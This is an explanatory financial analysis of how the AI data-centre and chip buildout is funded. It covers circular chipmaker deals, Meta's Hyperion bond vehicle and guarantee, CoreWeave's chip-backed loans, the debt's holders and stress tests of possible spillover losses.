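According to 樊's summary of the Fed's account, circular financing usually arises when a chipmaker guarantees the resale value of its chips so that a smaller company can borrow to buy them. The chipmaker or a hyperscaler often also takes shares in that company.

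When a supplier owns part of a customer, a fall in demand for the customer's product can reduce both the supplier's profits and the value of its stake. Suppose a chipmaker pays $10 billion for a tenth of an AI lab, and the lab promises to buy $50 billion of chips over five years. The chipmaker earns 50 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, so its shareholders expect $25 billion of profit from the orders, in addition to the $10 billion stake. Then the lab attracts 40% fewer paying users than forecast and can afford only $30 billion of chips.

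| | Before | After | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker's profit from the lab's orders | $25 billion | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Chipmaker's stake in the lab | $10 billion | $6 billion | $4 billion |
| Total | $35 billion | $21 billion | $14 billion |

A rival that had sold the same chips without buying shares in the lab would have lost only $10 billion. The chipmaker could enforce the contract, but then the lab would have to find $20 billion it is not earning, and the chipmaker's stake would lose more value.

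If a fund had lent $20 billion against the lab's promised payments, the same shortfall in users would also make that loan riskier. If the chipmaker had guaranteed the loan, it would bear part of the fund's loss. Vamvakidis and Wu describe this sequence, in which trouble at a company that has received investment lowers its suppliers' revenue forecasts and the value of their stakes in it, which then weakens the debt built on the deals.

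Nvidia's August guarantee covers a campus that the developer SB Energy is building in Ohio, where OpenAI is to pay rent. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Nvidia pays up to $105 billion if the tenant becomes insolvent or misses a payment and fails to make it up, and the limit shrinks over 20 years. Like Broadcom's guarantee for Anthropic's chips, this one could come due just as the guarantor was losing a customer.

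Circular deals can also make the industry look better than it is while demand is strong. In the example, the chipmaker's $10 billion investment may return as $10 billion of sales in the first year. Investors who treat those sales as independent evidence of demand will overestimate how much people outside the industry are willing to pay.

A circular deal can still be sound, because the supplier delivers real equipment and a lab with growing revenue can keep its promises. The risk depends on how much of the $1.4 trillion will eventually come from AI users, which the totals do not show.

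### How much of the boom is credit?

Van Nieuwerburgh's model campus, which costs $8.2 billion, offers a way to combine the layers. The building and power connections cost $2.6 billion of that, and if a developer borrows 75% of this part, it owes $1.95 billion. The share of debt in the whole campus then depends on who buys the $5.6 billion of computing equipment and how:

- If a hyperscaler pays for all of it from profits, debt covers 24% of the campus.
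- If the hyperscaler borrows a third of the money, about the ratio of its bond sales to its capital spending, debt covers 47%.
- If a neocloud buys the equipment and borrows 75% of the cost, debt covers 75%.

The middle case is close to a Morgan Stanley projection that Van Nieuwerburgh cites. In that projection, debt covers about 40% of the $2.9 trillion needed for hyperscalers' computing between 2025 and 2028, and equity, including the hyperscalers' own profits, covers the rest. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) similarly projected in December 2025 that about half of $5 trillion in AI infrastructure spending over five years would come from outside the hyperscalers, mostly as debt.

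Morgan Stanley's projection allowed for about $200 billion of corporate debt over four years, but the hyperscalers, the strongest borrowers, sold $120 billion of bonds in 2025 and will sell more than $305 billion in 2026, by the Bank of England's count. Some of these bonds replaced older ones, and the companies have also spent their own cash faster than expected, so the projected 40% debt share may not be far wrong. But Morgan Stanley expected private credit to supply about 70% of the debt, whereas in Hepp's count of $1.07 trillion, hyperscalers' bonds make up nearly half and private credit about a fifth. The true difference is probably smaller, because some of those bonds predate the boom and project loans may come partly from private funds.

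On these figures, profits and share sales still pay for somewhat more than half of the buildout, but the portion financed by debt has risen quickly since 2024.

AI borrowing has not yet become a boom in business debt across the whole economy. The Fed found that American business debt is still falling slowly relative to GDP, although it remains in the top quarter of its historical range. AI companies' debts are growing, so other companies' debts must be shrinking relative to GDP. The United States therefore remains outside the business red zone of Greenwood and colleagues, even though AI borrowing of more than $800 billion a year is close to the roughly $900 billion that could push the country in. That comparison leaves out the leases that have not yet started, and much of the $800 billion may repay older debt.

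Hyperscalers owe the most in dollars, but they also have the most income to repay it. Relative to what they own, developers probably owe the most, with lenders supplying 70% to 80% of the cost of their buildings. Some neoclouds may owe as much by that measure, and their equipment loses value faster than buildings do.

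## Who bears the loss in a data-centre vehicle or a chip-backed loan?

How much lenders lose when an AI project loses value can depend heavily on the contract. At Hyperion, a data-centre site in Louisiana, Meta has promised to cover most of any loss on the buildings. Lenders there would lose money mainly if Meta broke that promise or if the loss exceeded the amount it had promised to cover. Lenders to CoreWeave rely on rent from a few customers and, after those customers' contracts end, on what used AI chips can earn.

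### Hyperion's owners, lenders and tenant

Meta began building its Hyperion data centre in December 2024 as the sole owner. In October 2025 it sold 80% to funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl and kept 20%. A special-purpose vehicle called Beignet then sold $27.3 billion of bonds at 6.58% interest, about $18 billion of them to the bond manager Pimco. This debt covers roughly 90% of the project's value of about $30 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that the equivalent figure for Meta itself was 25% at book value.

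The size of the owners' stake is less clear. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that Blue Owl paid about $2.5 billion for its 80%. Meta (2025) announced that Blue Owl's funds had put in about $7 billion in cash and that Meta had taken out about $3 billion, but part of Blue Owl's cash came from the bond buyers. Roughly, the owners have $3 billion at stake and the lenders have $27 billion.

This money pays for buildings, power, cooling and network connections, but not chips. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, a site of Hyperion's size would also need about $58 billion of computing equipment.

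Meta will start paying rent in June 2029, according to *Credit's role in the AI Buildout* by the credit newsletter writer High Yield Harry. The first leases last four years and commit Meta to about $12.3 billion, according to its first-quarter accounts (Meta, 2026). Meta can then renew every four years until 2049, when the last bonds fall due.

Lenders usually want a longer commitment. If the vehicle repaid its bonds in equal yearly instalments from 2029 to 2049, it would pay about $2.5 billion a year and still owe about $24 billion in 2033, when the first leases end. Nearly 90% of the debt would depend on what Meta did next. Rating agencies give little or no value to renewals that a tenant can refuse, according to *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), a briefing from Clifford Chance, a law firm that worked on the deal.

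Meta filled this gap with a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up the difference if the site sells for less than an agreed floor. It works as follows:

1. At a renewal date, Meta gives up one or more of the buildings.
2. The vehicle offers those buildings for sale.
3. The proceeds go first to the bondholders and then to the owners.
4. If the buildings fetch less than the floor, Meta pays the shortfall.

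The floors add up to about $28 billion and fall over time. The guarantee lasts for the first 16 years of operations, which covers all four renewal dates, from 2033 to 2045. If Meta renews in 2045, it owes rent for the four years until the bonds mature.

The guarantee protects the owners too. *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC* (Miller, 2026) reproduces a *Wall Street Journal* report that Meta would have to cover Blue Owl's investment plus a modest profit. A Blue Owl manager told the newspaper the deal was "a fixed-income risk with an equity-like return".

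While Meta remains the tenant, lenders watch the debt service coverage ratio, which is the cash available to pay them divided by the payments due in the same period. *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026) cites Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $1.12 for each $1 due. On the equal-instalment schedule, that is $2.8 billion of cash a year against $2.5 billion of payments, so the cash could fall by about 11% before it no longer covered the payments.

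Schmedders, a finance professor at IMD Business School, considers this margin dangerously thin. Hyperion has one tenant paying a fixed rent, so a small shortfall is unlikely while the lease runs. A landlord with a hundred small tenants would need a wider margin, because some of them would always be leaving or paying late. The thin margin matters more if Meta leaves and the vehicle tries to re-let the site, because the new rent would have to be at least 89% of Meta's.

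### Dividing a $12 billion loss

Suppose Meta gives up the whole site and it sells for $18 billion, $12 billion less than it cost. For simplicity, suppose also that the vehicle still owes all $27 billion of its debt. The table shows who loses what under three floors. Meta reports the $28 billion floor, and the other two are invented.

| Floor | Meta pays | Lenders lose | Owners lose |
|---|---|---|---|
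| No guarantee | $0 | $9 billion | $3 billion |
| $20 billion | $2 billion | $7 billion | $3 billion |
| $24 billion | $6 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| $28 billion | $10 billion | $0 | $2 billion |

The total loss is $12 billion with or without the guarantee. Without it, the owners lose everything and the lenders lose a third of their money. With the guarantee's $28 billion floor, the lenders lose nothing and the owners keep $1 billion. Meta's shareholders bear $10 billion through the guarantee and another $0.4 billion through Meta's 20% stake. They would have borne the full $12 billion if Meta had built Hyperion with its own cash. So although debt finances 90% of the site, a loss on it would fall mostly on shareholders, as long as Meta honours the guarantee.

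In practice Meta cannot leave before 2033, by which time both the debt and the floor will be lower. On the equal-instalment schedule, the vehicle would owe $24 billion that year. If the floor had fallen to $25 billion, Meta would pay $7 billion and the lenders would again lose nothing. If it had fallen to $22 billion, the lenders would lose $2 billion even though Meta had kept its promise in full. According to Van Nieuwerburgh's slides for Markus' Academy, Meta and Blue Owl set the floors high enough to repay the bonds. The rating agency S&P judged, a little more cautiously, that the guarantee would be enough "in most plausible cases".

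Meta's payment also depends on how the shortfall is defined. Van Nieuwerburgh describes it as the gap between the floor and the sale price, but Meta's accounts refer to the site's fair value at the time. The sale price and fair value should be close in an orderly market. In a fire sale, a valuer might put the site at $22 billion when the best offer was $18 billion. If the contract used the valuer's figure, Meta would pay $6 billion instead of $10 billion, and lenders owed $27 billion would lose $3 billion.

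### If the same shock weakens Meta

Meta is most likely to leave if it needs less computing than it expected. Other large tenants would probably need less too, so the site would sell for a lower price just when Meta had to make up the difference. S&P thought the main risk was that Meta would leave because the site was no longer critical to its AI strategy. The Information reported that S&P's analysts considered the deal itself fairly risky, but less so with Meta's backing. Without that backing, Beignet's bonds would not have received their A+ rating, which is one notch below Meta's.

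A low sale price makes Meta's bill larger, but doesn't by itself leave Meta unable to pay. Meta made a profit of $26.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and ended the quarter with about $81 billion of unrestricted cash and securities. Advertising brought in 98% of its revenue. A $10 billion payment would therefore be painful but affordable unless advertising collapsed along with AI.

Meta has made many other commitments, though. It used the same structure for a campus in El Paso, Texas, with funds run by BlackRock, $12.5 billion of debt and a floor of about $13 billion. At the end of March 2026, it also had $183 billion of leases that had not started and $238 billion of purchase commitments. Most of these payments fall due over many years, and Meta would receive buildings or computing in return. But if AI demand fell far enough for Meta to abandon Hyperion, many of the other commitments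 would be poor value too.

If Meta could pay only half of the $10 billion it owed under the $28 billion floor, the vehicle would have $18 billion from the sale and $5 billion from Meta. The owners would lose their whole $3 billion, and the lenders would lose $4 billion, compared with $9 billion if there were no guarantee.

A milder version has already begun. S&P now has a negative outlook on Meta, and Schmedders reports that it gave the vehicles behind Hyperion and El Paso the same outlook. This did not require a problem at either building site. An investor who holds bonds from both vehicles to spread the risk is still relying on Meta's promises for both.

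### Why little of this appears among Meta's debts

Meta does not include Beignet's $27.3 billion of bonds in its own debt. Under American accounting rules, a company must include a vehicle's debts if it controls the decisions that most affect the vehicle's results. Meta concluded that those would be decisions about finding new tenants and selling buildings, which it did not have the power to make.

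Meta also leaves out most of its possible payments. It counts only the first four years of rent as a commitment, because the rules exclude renewals below a certain likelihood, which Van Nieuwerburgh puts at 70%. It records no liability for the guarantee because it does not think a payment is probable. Van Nieuwerburgh calls this regulatory arbitrage, since Meta will either renew and owe rent or leave and owe money under the guarantee. That is slightly too strong, because Meta could leave and owe nothing if the site sold for more than the floor, but his point would hold in a correction.

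Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the decision to keep the vehicle off Meta's books, but IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) reports that EY also listed it as a critical audit matter, meaning that it required especially difficult judgement. IFR also reports that S&P gives the guarantee no value when it adds up Meta's debts. Yet the guarantee helps to justify S&P's high rating for Beignet's bonds. These judgements can both be right, because a payment that is unlikely to be needed adds little to Meta's expected debts but still protects bondholders if it comes due. They are hard to reconcile only if investors count on Meta's guarantee when they judge the bonds but ignore it when they judge Meta.

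Meta publicly reports a maximum loss of $46 billion from Hyperion, made up of its stake, its future contributions, the first leases and the full guarantee. That figure overstates the danger, because Meta would owe the full $28 billion under the guarantee only if the site were worth nothing. The vehicle is harder to study, because it sold its bonds privately and does not have to file annual accounts with American regulators.

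Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that Meta's rent will cover more than $5 billion of extra interest over the life of the bonds, because Beignet borrows at a rate at least one percentage point higher than Meta would. He thinks Meta accepts this because a company with few buildings and little debt has a higher share price. If so, shareholders benefit while AI thrives, but may discover in a correction that the company had more fixed costs than its balance sheet showed.

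### Louisiana's electricity customers

Some of the loss could fall on people outside the deal. The utility Entergy Louisiana is building three gas-fired power stations for Hyperion, at an initially estimated cost of $3.2 billion. Entergy's contract with the site lasts 15 years, but the power stations should take 30 years to pay off.

Miller, a lawyer for two non-profit groups that opposed the plan, asked the state regulator in January 2026 to investigate. She argues that Meta could leave in 2033 and that other customers might then have to pay for power stations nobody needed. Entergy had told the regulator that minimum charges, exit payments, credit insurance and a guarantee from the site's parent company would protect those customers. Miller replies that Meta signed the guarantee when it was the sole parent, and that the guarantee is capped and may no longer be enforceable.

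The 15-year power contract would continue after the four-year lease ended, because a subsidiary of the venture signed it and would still owe the money. A new tenant would also need electricity. The utility's customers would be exposed to a loss if the site stood empty, the subsidiary had no income and the bondholders were paid before the utility. Miller's witness, the energy consultant Catherine Kunkel, found it unclear who would be paid first.

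### How a loan against chips works

CoreWeave, whose finances came under strain in October 2026, borrows through delayed-draw term loans. The lenders agree to lend up to a set amount, and the company draws the money in stages as chips arrive. A subsidiary usually owns the chips and holds the customer contracts that will pay for them, and the lenders have first claim on both. Funds run by Blackstone, Magnetar and Carlyle were among the lenders on a $7.5 billion loan in 2024.

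In a typical loan of this kind, the customer's rent goes into an account that the lenders control. The money then pays, in order:

1. the running costs, such as electricity and space in a data centre;
2. interest and principal on the loan;
3. any reserve that the lenders require;
4. the parent company, which uses what is left to pay its own staff and bondholders.

An invented example shows how the length of the loan affects each group. A subsidiary buys $10 billion of chips with an $8 billion loan at 8% interest and $2 billion from its parent. A customer agrees to pay $3.5 billion a year for four years. Running costs are $1 billion a year, leaving $2.5 billion a year for the lenders and the parent.

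| | Loan repaid over 4 years | Loan repaid over 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly payment to lenders | $2.4 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Cash for each $1 due | $1.04 | $1.44 |
| Left for the parent each year | $0.1 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Still owed when the contract ends | $0 | $3.1 billion |

The four-year loan leaves little spare cash each year, but the contract repays all of it. The six-year loan looks much safer by the coverage ratio and gives the parent more money every year, but it leaves $3.1 billion to recover from four-year-old chips with no tenant. According to Schmedders, CoreWeave has a loan that runs about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind it, the same gap as in the example. So a high coverage ratio can be a sign that borrower and lender have pushed the risk into later years.

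Suppose the customer leaves after four years and the rental price has halved. The subsidiary then earns $1.75 billion a year and pays $1 billion in running costs, which leaves $0.75 billion a year for lenders who expect $1.7 billion. Two more years of those reduced payments would be worth about $1.3 billion when the customer leaves. If the chips were worthless afterwards, the lenders would lose about $1.7 billion.

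The parent's bondholders would receive nothing from this subsidiary, because the chip lenders are paid first. Payments of $0.8 billion a year would already have stopped. If the parent had guaranteed the loan, the chip lenders could also claim their missing $1.7 billion from the parent's other assets, competing with the bondholders for them.

Running costs don't fall with the rent, so a 50% cut in rent reduces the cash left after those costs by 70%, and a 71% cut removes all of it. Rent can fall by only about 22% before there is too little cash to repay the six-year loan in full.

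CoreWeave's best protection is the quality of its customers. Microsoft supplied about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, and the company's $8.5 billion loan of March 2026 received an investment-grade rating because of its contracts with Microsoft and Meta. But a contract with Microsoft protects lenders only until it ends, and CoreWeave depends so heavily on Microsoft that it has little power to negotiate the renewal.

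### What is a used chip worth?

Estimates of how long an AI chip stays useful range from two years to more than six. Van Nieuwerburgh uses four to six years for chip-backed securities and warns of a high risk that the chips will become obsolete. Capacity's *Meta's $12bn El Paso bond exposes AI debt repricing* puts it at three to five years and contrasts this with bonds that run to 2049. That contrast applies only indirectly to Hyperion, whose bonds paid for buildings. Meta's four-year leases roughly match the life of a generation of chips, so at each renewal Meta will be deciding whether to refill the buildings with new chips, and its old ones will give it little reason to stay.

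Companies choose, within limits, how many years of useful life to assign to their servers in their accounts. CoreWeave spreads the cost of its servers over six years. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened the life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that servers really last two to three years, and that the largest technology companies were therefore overstating their profits.

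According to Meta's accounts, its servers and network equipment had cost $106 billion by the end of March 2026. It recorded $4.4 billion of depreciation on them that quarter, which implies a life of roughly six years. If the equipment lasted only four years, depreciation would rise by about $8 billion a year, which Meta could absorb, given that it earned $26.8 billion in one quarter.

A chip lender has less room for losses. In the example, if the chips are depreciated over six years, their book value after four years is $3.3 billion, slightly more than the $3.1 billion still owed. Depreciated over five years, they have a book value of $2 billion, which no longer covers the loan, and over four years it is zero. The depreciation period doesn't change the chips' resale price, so assuming a long life can make a risky loan look safe until the chips have to be sold.

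Market prices provide evidence for both sides. During the shortage of 2023, some suppliers charged around $8 an hour to rent Nvidia's H100, then the leading AI chip. By the end of 2024, many were charging between $2 and $3, as supply caught up and newer chips neared release. A fall of about 70% would leave the lenders in the example with almost nothing once the contract ended.

The best evidence on the other side comes from CoreWeave, which told investors in November 2025 that a customer with more than 10,000 H100s had renewed early, at a price within 5% of the original. At that price, the borrower in the example would have no difficulty repaying the six-year loan. The two findings are compatible because the $8 price was for short rentals during a panic, while large customers had negotiated lower prices in multi-year contracts. But CoreWeave had a reason to publicise its best renewal, and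 the customer renewed while demand for AI was growing fast. A lender can learn little from either number about what chips would earn in a correction.

Power shortages keep old chips in use by delaying new data centres. But an operator short of power may also replace a working chip with a new one that earns more from the same electricity.

Lenders can protect themselves by requiring faster repayment and more money from shareholders. The *Wall Street Journal* report that Miller attached describes a vehicle planned in 2025 to buy chips for Elon Musk's company xAI, with up to $12.5 billion of debt and $7.5 billion from shareholders. The lenders were to receive 10.5% interest and be fully repaid within five years, with the average dollar repaid after two and a half. The shareholders' return was to depend mostly on the chips' value after that. A fall in resale prices would hurt these shareholders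 first, whereas in the six-year example it hurts the lenders as soon as the customer's contract ends.

### Nvidia's promise to buy what CoreWeave cannot sell

Nvidia's promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until 2032 also protects CoreWeave's lenders. If a customer left and nobody replaced it, Nvidia would pay for the idle chips, so its shareholders would bear some of the loss that would otherwise fall on the lenders. Nvidia's business is much larger than CoreWeave's and could absorb the loss more easily.

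Nvidia's $6.3 billion promise is small compared with what CoreWeave has borrowed, and is less than the March 2026 loan alone. In the example, an empty site with $10 billion of chips would lose $3.5 billion of rent a year, so the whole promise would replace less than two years of rent. Nvidia would also have to pay while its own chip sales were falling, the same weakness that Hepp saw in Broadcom's guarantee for Anthropic's chips. But Nvidia could still pay $6.3 billion after months without selling a new chip, so the size of the promise is a bigger problem than its reliability.

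Meta has made a similar commitment to a cloud company that it does not name in its accounts. Meta may have to buy up to $14.7 billion of computing over five years, less whatever the company sells to other customers. These backstops let neoclouds borrow more cheaply, but they make large technology companies the buyers of last resort for capacity they may not need.

### The case that losses would stay contained

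Defenders of these deals point to their fixed terms. Beignet's bondholders cannot demand early repayment, and the vehicle repays them gradually until 2049, so it never has to find a new lender in a bad year. Even if the bonds lost a third of their market value, nobody would have to sell the site. Kiyotaki and Moore's spiral, in which falling prices force indebted owners to sell, cannot easily start while Meta pays its rent.

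Other data-centre loans lack this protection. The *Wall Street Journal* report also covers a $38 billion construction loan for sites in Texas and Wisconsin that Oracle will rent for OpenAI's use. Oracle signed a 15-year lease, but the loan falls due after five, so the developer must refinance it long before the rent could repay it.

A data-centre bond can do without a residual value guarantee if a strong tenant has signed a long lease. The rating agency KBRA noted that repayment of a $14 billion bond for a Michigan campus leased to Oracle does not rely on a lease renewal. The bond's coverage ratio averages 1.14, close to Hyperion's 1.12, but KBRA rated it BBB, well below Beignet's A+ from S&P. Oracle is a weaker company than Meta but has made a firmer commitment. Michigan's lenders would therefore be safer than Hyperion's in a slump that made tenants want to leave, but less safe in one that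 bankrupted tenants.

Clifford Chance found that investors also distinguish between a tenant and a guarantor. Two similar data-centre bonds came to market about six weeks apart in 2026. The one with an investment-grade hyperscaler as tenant paid about 0.2 percentage points less interest than the one where a hyperscaler guaranteed an unrated tenant's rent. The firm acknowledges that different timing and building risks may explain part of the gap.

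The second protection is that a site can find another user. Van Nieuwerburgh sums up the optimists' view as "compute is compute", and in March 2026 he found data-centre vacancies at a record low and rents rising at a record pace. Developers were also building mainly for tenants who had already signed. Finding another user is a good protection if a single AI lab or neocloud fails, but a poor one in a correction, when most possible replacements would be cutting back at the same time.

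The legal structure also limits the damage, because lenders can claim only the site, the rent and the guarantee. Beignet's failure would not by itself bankrupt Meta or Blue Owl. Many of the investors are pension funds, bond funds and other lenders with little debt of their own. Van Nieuwerburgh cites this as a reason to think the risk is held by those best able to bear it.

These arguments work best for deals like Hyperion. Clifford Chance classifies a separate group of bonds as below investment grade because the hyperscaler's support is capped, missing, or starts only when rent payments do. If construction stops or the finished building loses value, those bondholders bear any loss the owners' stake can't cover, as lenders do in the Hyperion example, where they lose $9 billion without a guarantee.

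## Could losses on AI debt spread through the financial system?

A loss on AI debt spreads when it forces the lender to sell other assets or turn away other borrowers. A bank with little capital would have to do one or the other, while a pension fund that owns a Hyperion bond can record the loss and hold the bond until 2049. Most of the riskier AI debt belongs to investors who can wait, so a banking crisis that begins with AI loans looks unlikely for now. But the links between these investors and banks are growing, and nobody can measure them well.

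### Who holds the debt

Chicago Booth's map covers about $1.07 trillion of debt. Bond funds, insurers, pension funds and similar institutions hold the largest part, about $520 billion of ordinary hyperscaler bonds. The economist Torsten Slok (2026) points out that insurers and pension funds are natural buyers of long bonds because they owe money decades from now. Banks provide many of the project loans but usually hold the senior part. Private credit funds and vehicles set up for AI infrastructure hold most of the junior positions. Insurers owned by private equity firms, pension plans and endowments supply most of the money in those funds, and individuals supply some.

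These holders differ in how they would react to a fall in prices.

| Holder | Has it borrowed? | Can people take money out? | What falling prices may force it to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-end private credit fund | Modestly, often from banks | Not until the fund winds up | Repay part of a bank loan |
| Private credit fund with regular withdrawals | Yes, from banks and bond buyers | Usually each quarter, up to a limit | Sell loans or borrow more to pay people who leave |
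| Bond mutual fund | Usually very little | Any day | Sell bonds if investors leave |
| Life insurer | It owes its policyholders | Some can, often for a fee | Find more capital if its bonds lose their ratings |
| Pension fund | Sometimes, through derivatives | Mostly not before retirement | Put up cash against losing derivatives |
| Hedge fund | Often heavily | At intervals, with notice | Sell quickly when its lenders want more collateral |
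| Bank | Yes, for most of its funding | Depositors can, any day | Cut lending if its capital runs short |

*Stress in global private credit markets and its implications*, a study for the European Central Bank (ECB) by Cera, Dieckelmann and colleagues (2026), puts average leverage at about 30% for American private credit funds and 40% for similar funds in the euro area. That is low compared with banks. But the companies that borrow from the funds have debts of their own, and so do some of the funds' investors.

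Suppose a fund has lent $60 million to a company worth $100 million, and financed $18 million of that loan with a bank credit line. If the company's value falls to $40 million, the fund loses $20 million, which is nearly half of the $42 million its investors put in. The bank would lose money only if the company's value fell below $18 million. Someone who had borrowed to invest in the fund could lose all their own money long before then.

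### How private credit funds value loans and limit withdrawals

A fund can value an asset at its market price or at the price of a similar asset that trades. Most private loans have neither price, so the manager uses a model. Tymoigne describes the inputs as the manager's own estimates of how likely the borrower is to default, how much the fund would lose if the borrower defaulted, and what the loan will pay.

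Small changes to these inputs can significantly change a loan's value. A manager who thinks 10% is a fair return would value a five-year, $100 million loan that pays 10% a year at $100 million. A buyer who wants 13% would pay about $89 million, even if both expect the borrower to make every payment. The stated value can therefore exceed what the loan would sell for even when the manager is honest.

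The lag does little harm in a closed-end fund, because investors can't withdraw at the stated value. It matters more for business development companies, American funds that lend mainly to small and medium-sized firms. They managed about $400 billion of private debt at the end of 2024. Investors in the fastest-growing kind, which doesn't trade on an exchange, can usually ask for their money back each quarter at the manager's valuation, but the fund can limit how much it pays out.

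Withdrawal requests rose sharply in early 2026. According to Cera and colleagues, investors worried that better AI models would ruin some of the software companies to which the funds had lent. Because AI's success set off this episode, it is weak evidence of what would happen if AI failed, but it did test the limits on withdrawals. Some funds paid everyone in full, and others capped payments at the limit in their contracts.

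In February, Blue Owl, whose funds own most of Hyperion, ended regular withdrawals from one fund for individual investors, sold some loans and arranged to return money in instalments. In April it capped withdrawals from two larger funds at 5%, after investors asked to withdraw several times as much. These funds mainly lent to companies, so investors were not reacting to Hyperion.

A cap on withdrawals prevents a fire sale of the loans, but it also gives investors a reason to ask for more than they want. If investors request 20% of a fund and the cap is 5%, each gets a quarter of what they requested, so someone who wants $10,000 and expects this may ask for $40,000. Large requests therefore overstate how much investors want to withdraw, though they can still frighten others. An investor who needs cash and can't get it from the fund has to sell something else, which is one way trouble can spread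 from private loans to public markets.

### The links to banks and life insurers

Banks lend to private credit funds, to the investors in those funds and to the companies that borrow from them. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, counts about $220 billion of bank credit lines to private credit, including unused amounts. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) reports that commercial estimates range from $270 billion to $500 billion. Most of this credit is unrelated to AI.

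The unused lines matter because borrowers tend to draw on them at the same time. Vamvakidis and Wu note that direct-lending funds have promised companies money on demand. If bond markets closed to a neocloud, it could draw on its fund, and the fund could draw on its bank. The bank would then be lending more just when it wanted to be careful, and it would probably turn down another borrower. A study quoted in PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Tap Private Credit to Fuel AI Growth* makes a similar point about banks' funding lines to AI vehicles, and adds that guarantees could also spread the shock if they came due.

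Life insurers' links to private credit depend partly on capital rules. Tymoigne reports that an American insurer with an unlisted stake in a private fund must hold capital equal to 49% of the stake's value. If a special-purpose vehicle buys the same stake and issues rated notes against it, the insurer has to hold at most 15% against the notes. The lower charge is partly fair, because noteholders are paid before the vehicle's shareholders. But repayment still depends on the same loans, and the insurer has less capital to absorb a loss if the rating is wrong.

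Private equity firms have also bought life insurers. The US insurers they own held more than $700 billion of investments at the end of 2024. Apollo, which helped to raise the $35 billion for Anthropic's chips, owns the insurer Athene. A firm that owns an insurer can arrange a loan and place it with that insurer, without an outside buyer having to check the price. Policyholders rarely withdraw their money as fast as bank depositors, so a run on such an insurer is less likely than a run on a bank, but still possible.

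### One tenant behind several investments

Beignet and Sopaipilla, the vehicles that borrowed for Meta's sites in Louisiana and Texas, have different majority owners and separate bondholders, but S&P's negative outlook on Meta extended to both. Schmedders uses them to show how risk can spread between investments that look unrelated.

An outlook indicates which way a rating might move. A one-notch downgrade would leave Meta and both vehicles well inside investment grade, so few holders would have to sell. If a tenant were rated closer to junk, a single downgrade could push several bonds below investment grade at once, and many insurers and bond funds would then want to sell the same kind of debt.

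Investors can lose money this way without any borrower defaulting. For example, a hypothetical pension fund with $100 billion holds $3 billion of Nvidia shares, $300 million of Beignet bonds, $200 million in a fund that lends to neoclouds and $200 million in a fund that develops data centres. A different team manages each investment. Meta then announces that it will build much less but will keep all its existing commitments.

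| Holding | Assumed fall | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia shares | 20% | $600 million |
| Beignet bonds | 8%, if buyers want one more percentage point of yield | $24 million |
| Neocloud loans | 5% | $10 million |
| Data-centre developer | 20% | $40 million |

The fund loses $674 million, about 0.7% of its assets, which it can easily bear. Almost nine-tenths of the loss comes from shares. But other investors hold the same mixture and lose money on the same day, so most of a developer's usual lenders would be cautious at once when it needed a new loan. Schmedders expects this caution to worsen a slowdown in AI investment.

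Hepp also points out that a neocloud can count a long-term agreement to buy its computing as future sales, while its lender treats the same agreement as evidence of safe income. His working paper, *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex*, argues that such promises work almost like credit. They raise the value of the company that receives them, which lets it borrow more to build data centres. If investors come to doubt the promises, the company's value falls and it can borrow less.

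A lender can get rid of its exposure only by passing it to another lender. Funds run by Pimco bought most of Beignet's bonds and then, in April 2026, $10 billion of debt for an Oracle data centre. By late October they had sold about half of each holding at a profit, before prices fell. The new owners depend on the same tenants. Some exposure has also reached ordinary savers. In August 2026 a Fidelity mutual fund had more than 1.6% of its portfolio in CoreWeave bonds, so if those bonds lost half their value, the fund would lose about 0.8%.

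### What the stress tests assume

Three recent exercises are often cited together, although they tested different things.

| Exercise | Assumed shock | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago Booth | A severe repricing of AI debt, with AI-linked shares losing $10–14 trillion | Lenders lose $60–140 billion, mostly outside banks |
| Cera and colleagues | Widespread private credit defaults, then a 30% fall in shares and a 25% fall in high-yield bonds | Euro-area banks lose at most 1.3% of their equity; insurers and pension funds lose far more |
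| IMF | A general adverse scenario for the world's banks | Banks with 22% of global bank assets end up below their capital limits |

The losses Chicago Booth estimates equal 6% to 13% of the debt it maps. Hepp expects strong companies to pay higher interest rather than default. If hyperscalers repay their $520 billion in full, the whole loss falls on the other $545 billion, equal to 11% to 26% of that debt. By comparison, high-yield bonds lost roughly 10% to defaults in 2002, the worst year of the telecoms bust. So his severe case is harsh for developers, neoclouds and private funds, but not absurd.

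Cera and colleagues assumed that 10% of ordinary private loans default and lose half their value, and that 30% of loans to software firms default and lose 80%. Shaping Tomorrow describes this scenario as a disappointment in AI revenue, but the largest shock is to software companies, which AI might harm if it works well. The exercise holds the prices of investment-grade bonds constant, so it leaves out the hyperscaler bonds that make up nearly half of AI debt.

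Even so, it shows that most of the damage would come from outside private credit. Insurers in the euro area hold about €211 billion of private credit. If all of it had gone to software firms, they would lose about €51 billion, or 24%. FStech's *Eurozone not systemically vulnerable to private credit risks, ECB says* puts their total loss at more than €300 billion, so at least five-sixths comes from other assets, above all shares. The Portugal Post (2026) gives the loss as about 4% of insurers' assets and 5% to 6% of pension funds'. Private credit is only 1.4% of pension funds' assets, so a 24% loss on it would cost them a third of one per cent of their assets. Customers whose policies follow the market would bear some of the insurers' loss.

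The IMF's 22% is up from 18% a year earlier, and according to Vamvakidis and Wu, these weaker banks are increasing their links with funds and other non-banks. The 22% comes from a general downturn scenario, so it is not an estimate of losses on AI. In January 2026 the IMF came closer to modelling a correction, estimating that a moderate fall in AI shares together with tighter lending would reduce global growth that year by about 0.4 percentage points.

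### What happened in November 2026

Falling share prices in the autumn were a partial test of whether losses spread. Morningstar reports that companies on the Nasdaq exchange lost more than $4 trillion of value in one week in November, before prices partly recovered. The Bank of England concluded in its November report that hedge funds cutting their borrowing had made some price swings larger, but that spillovers between markets had been limited.

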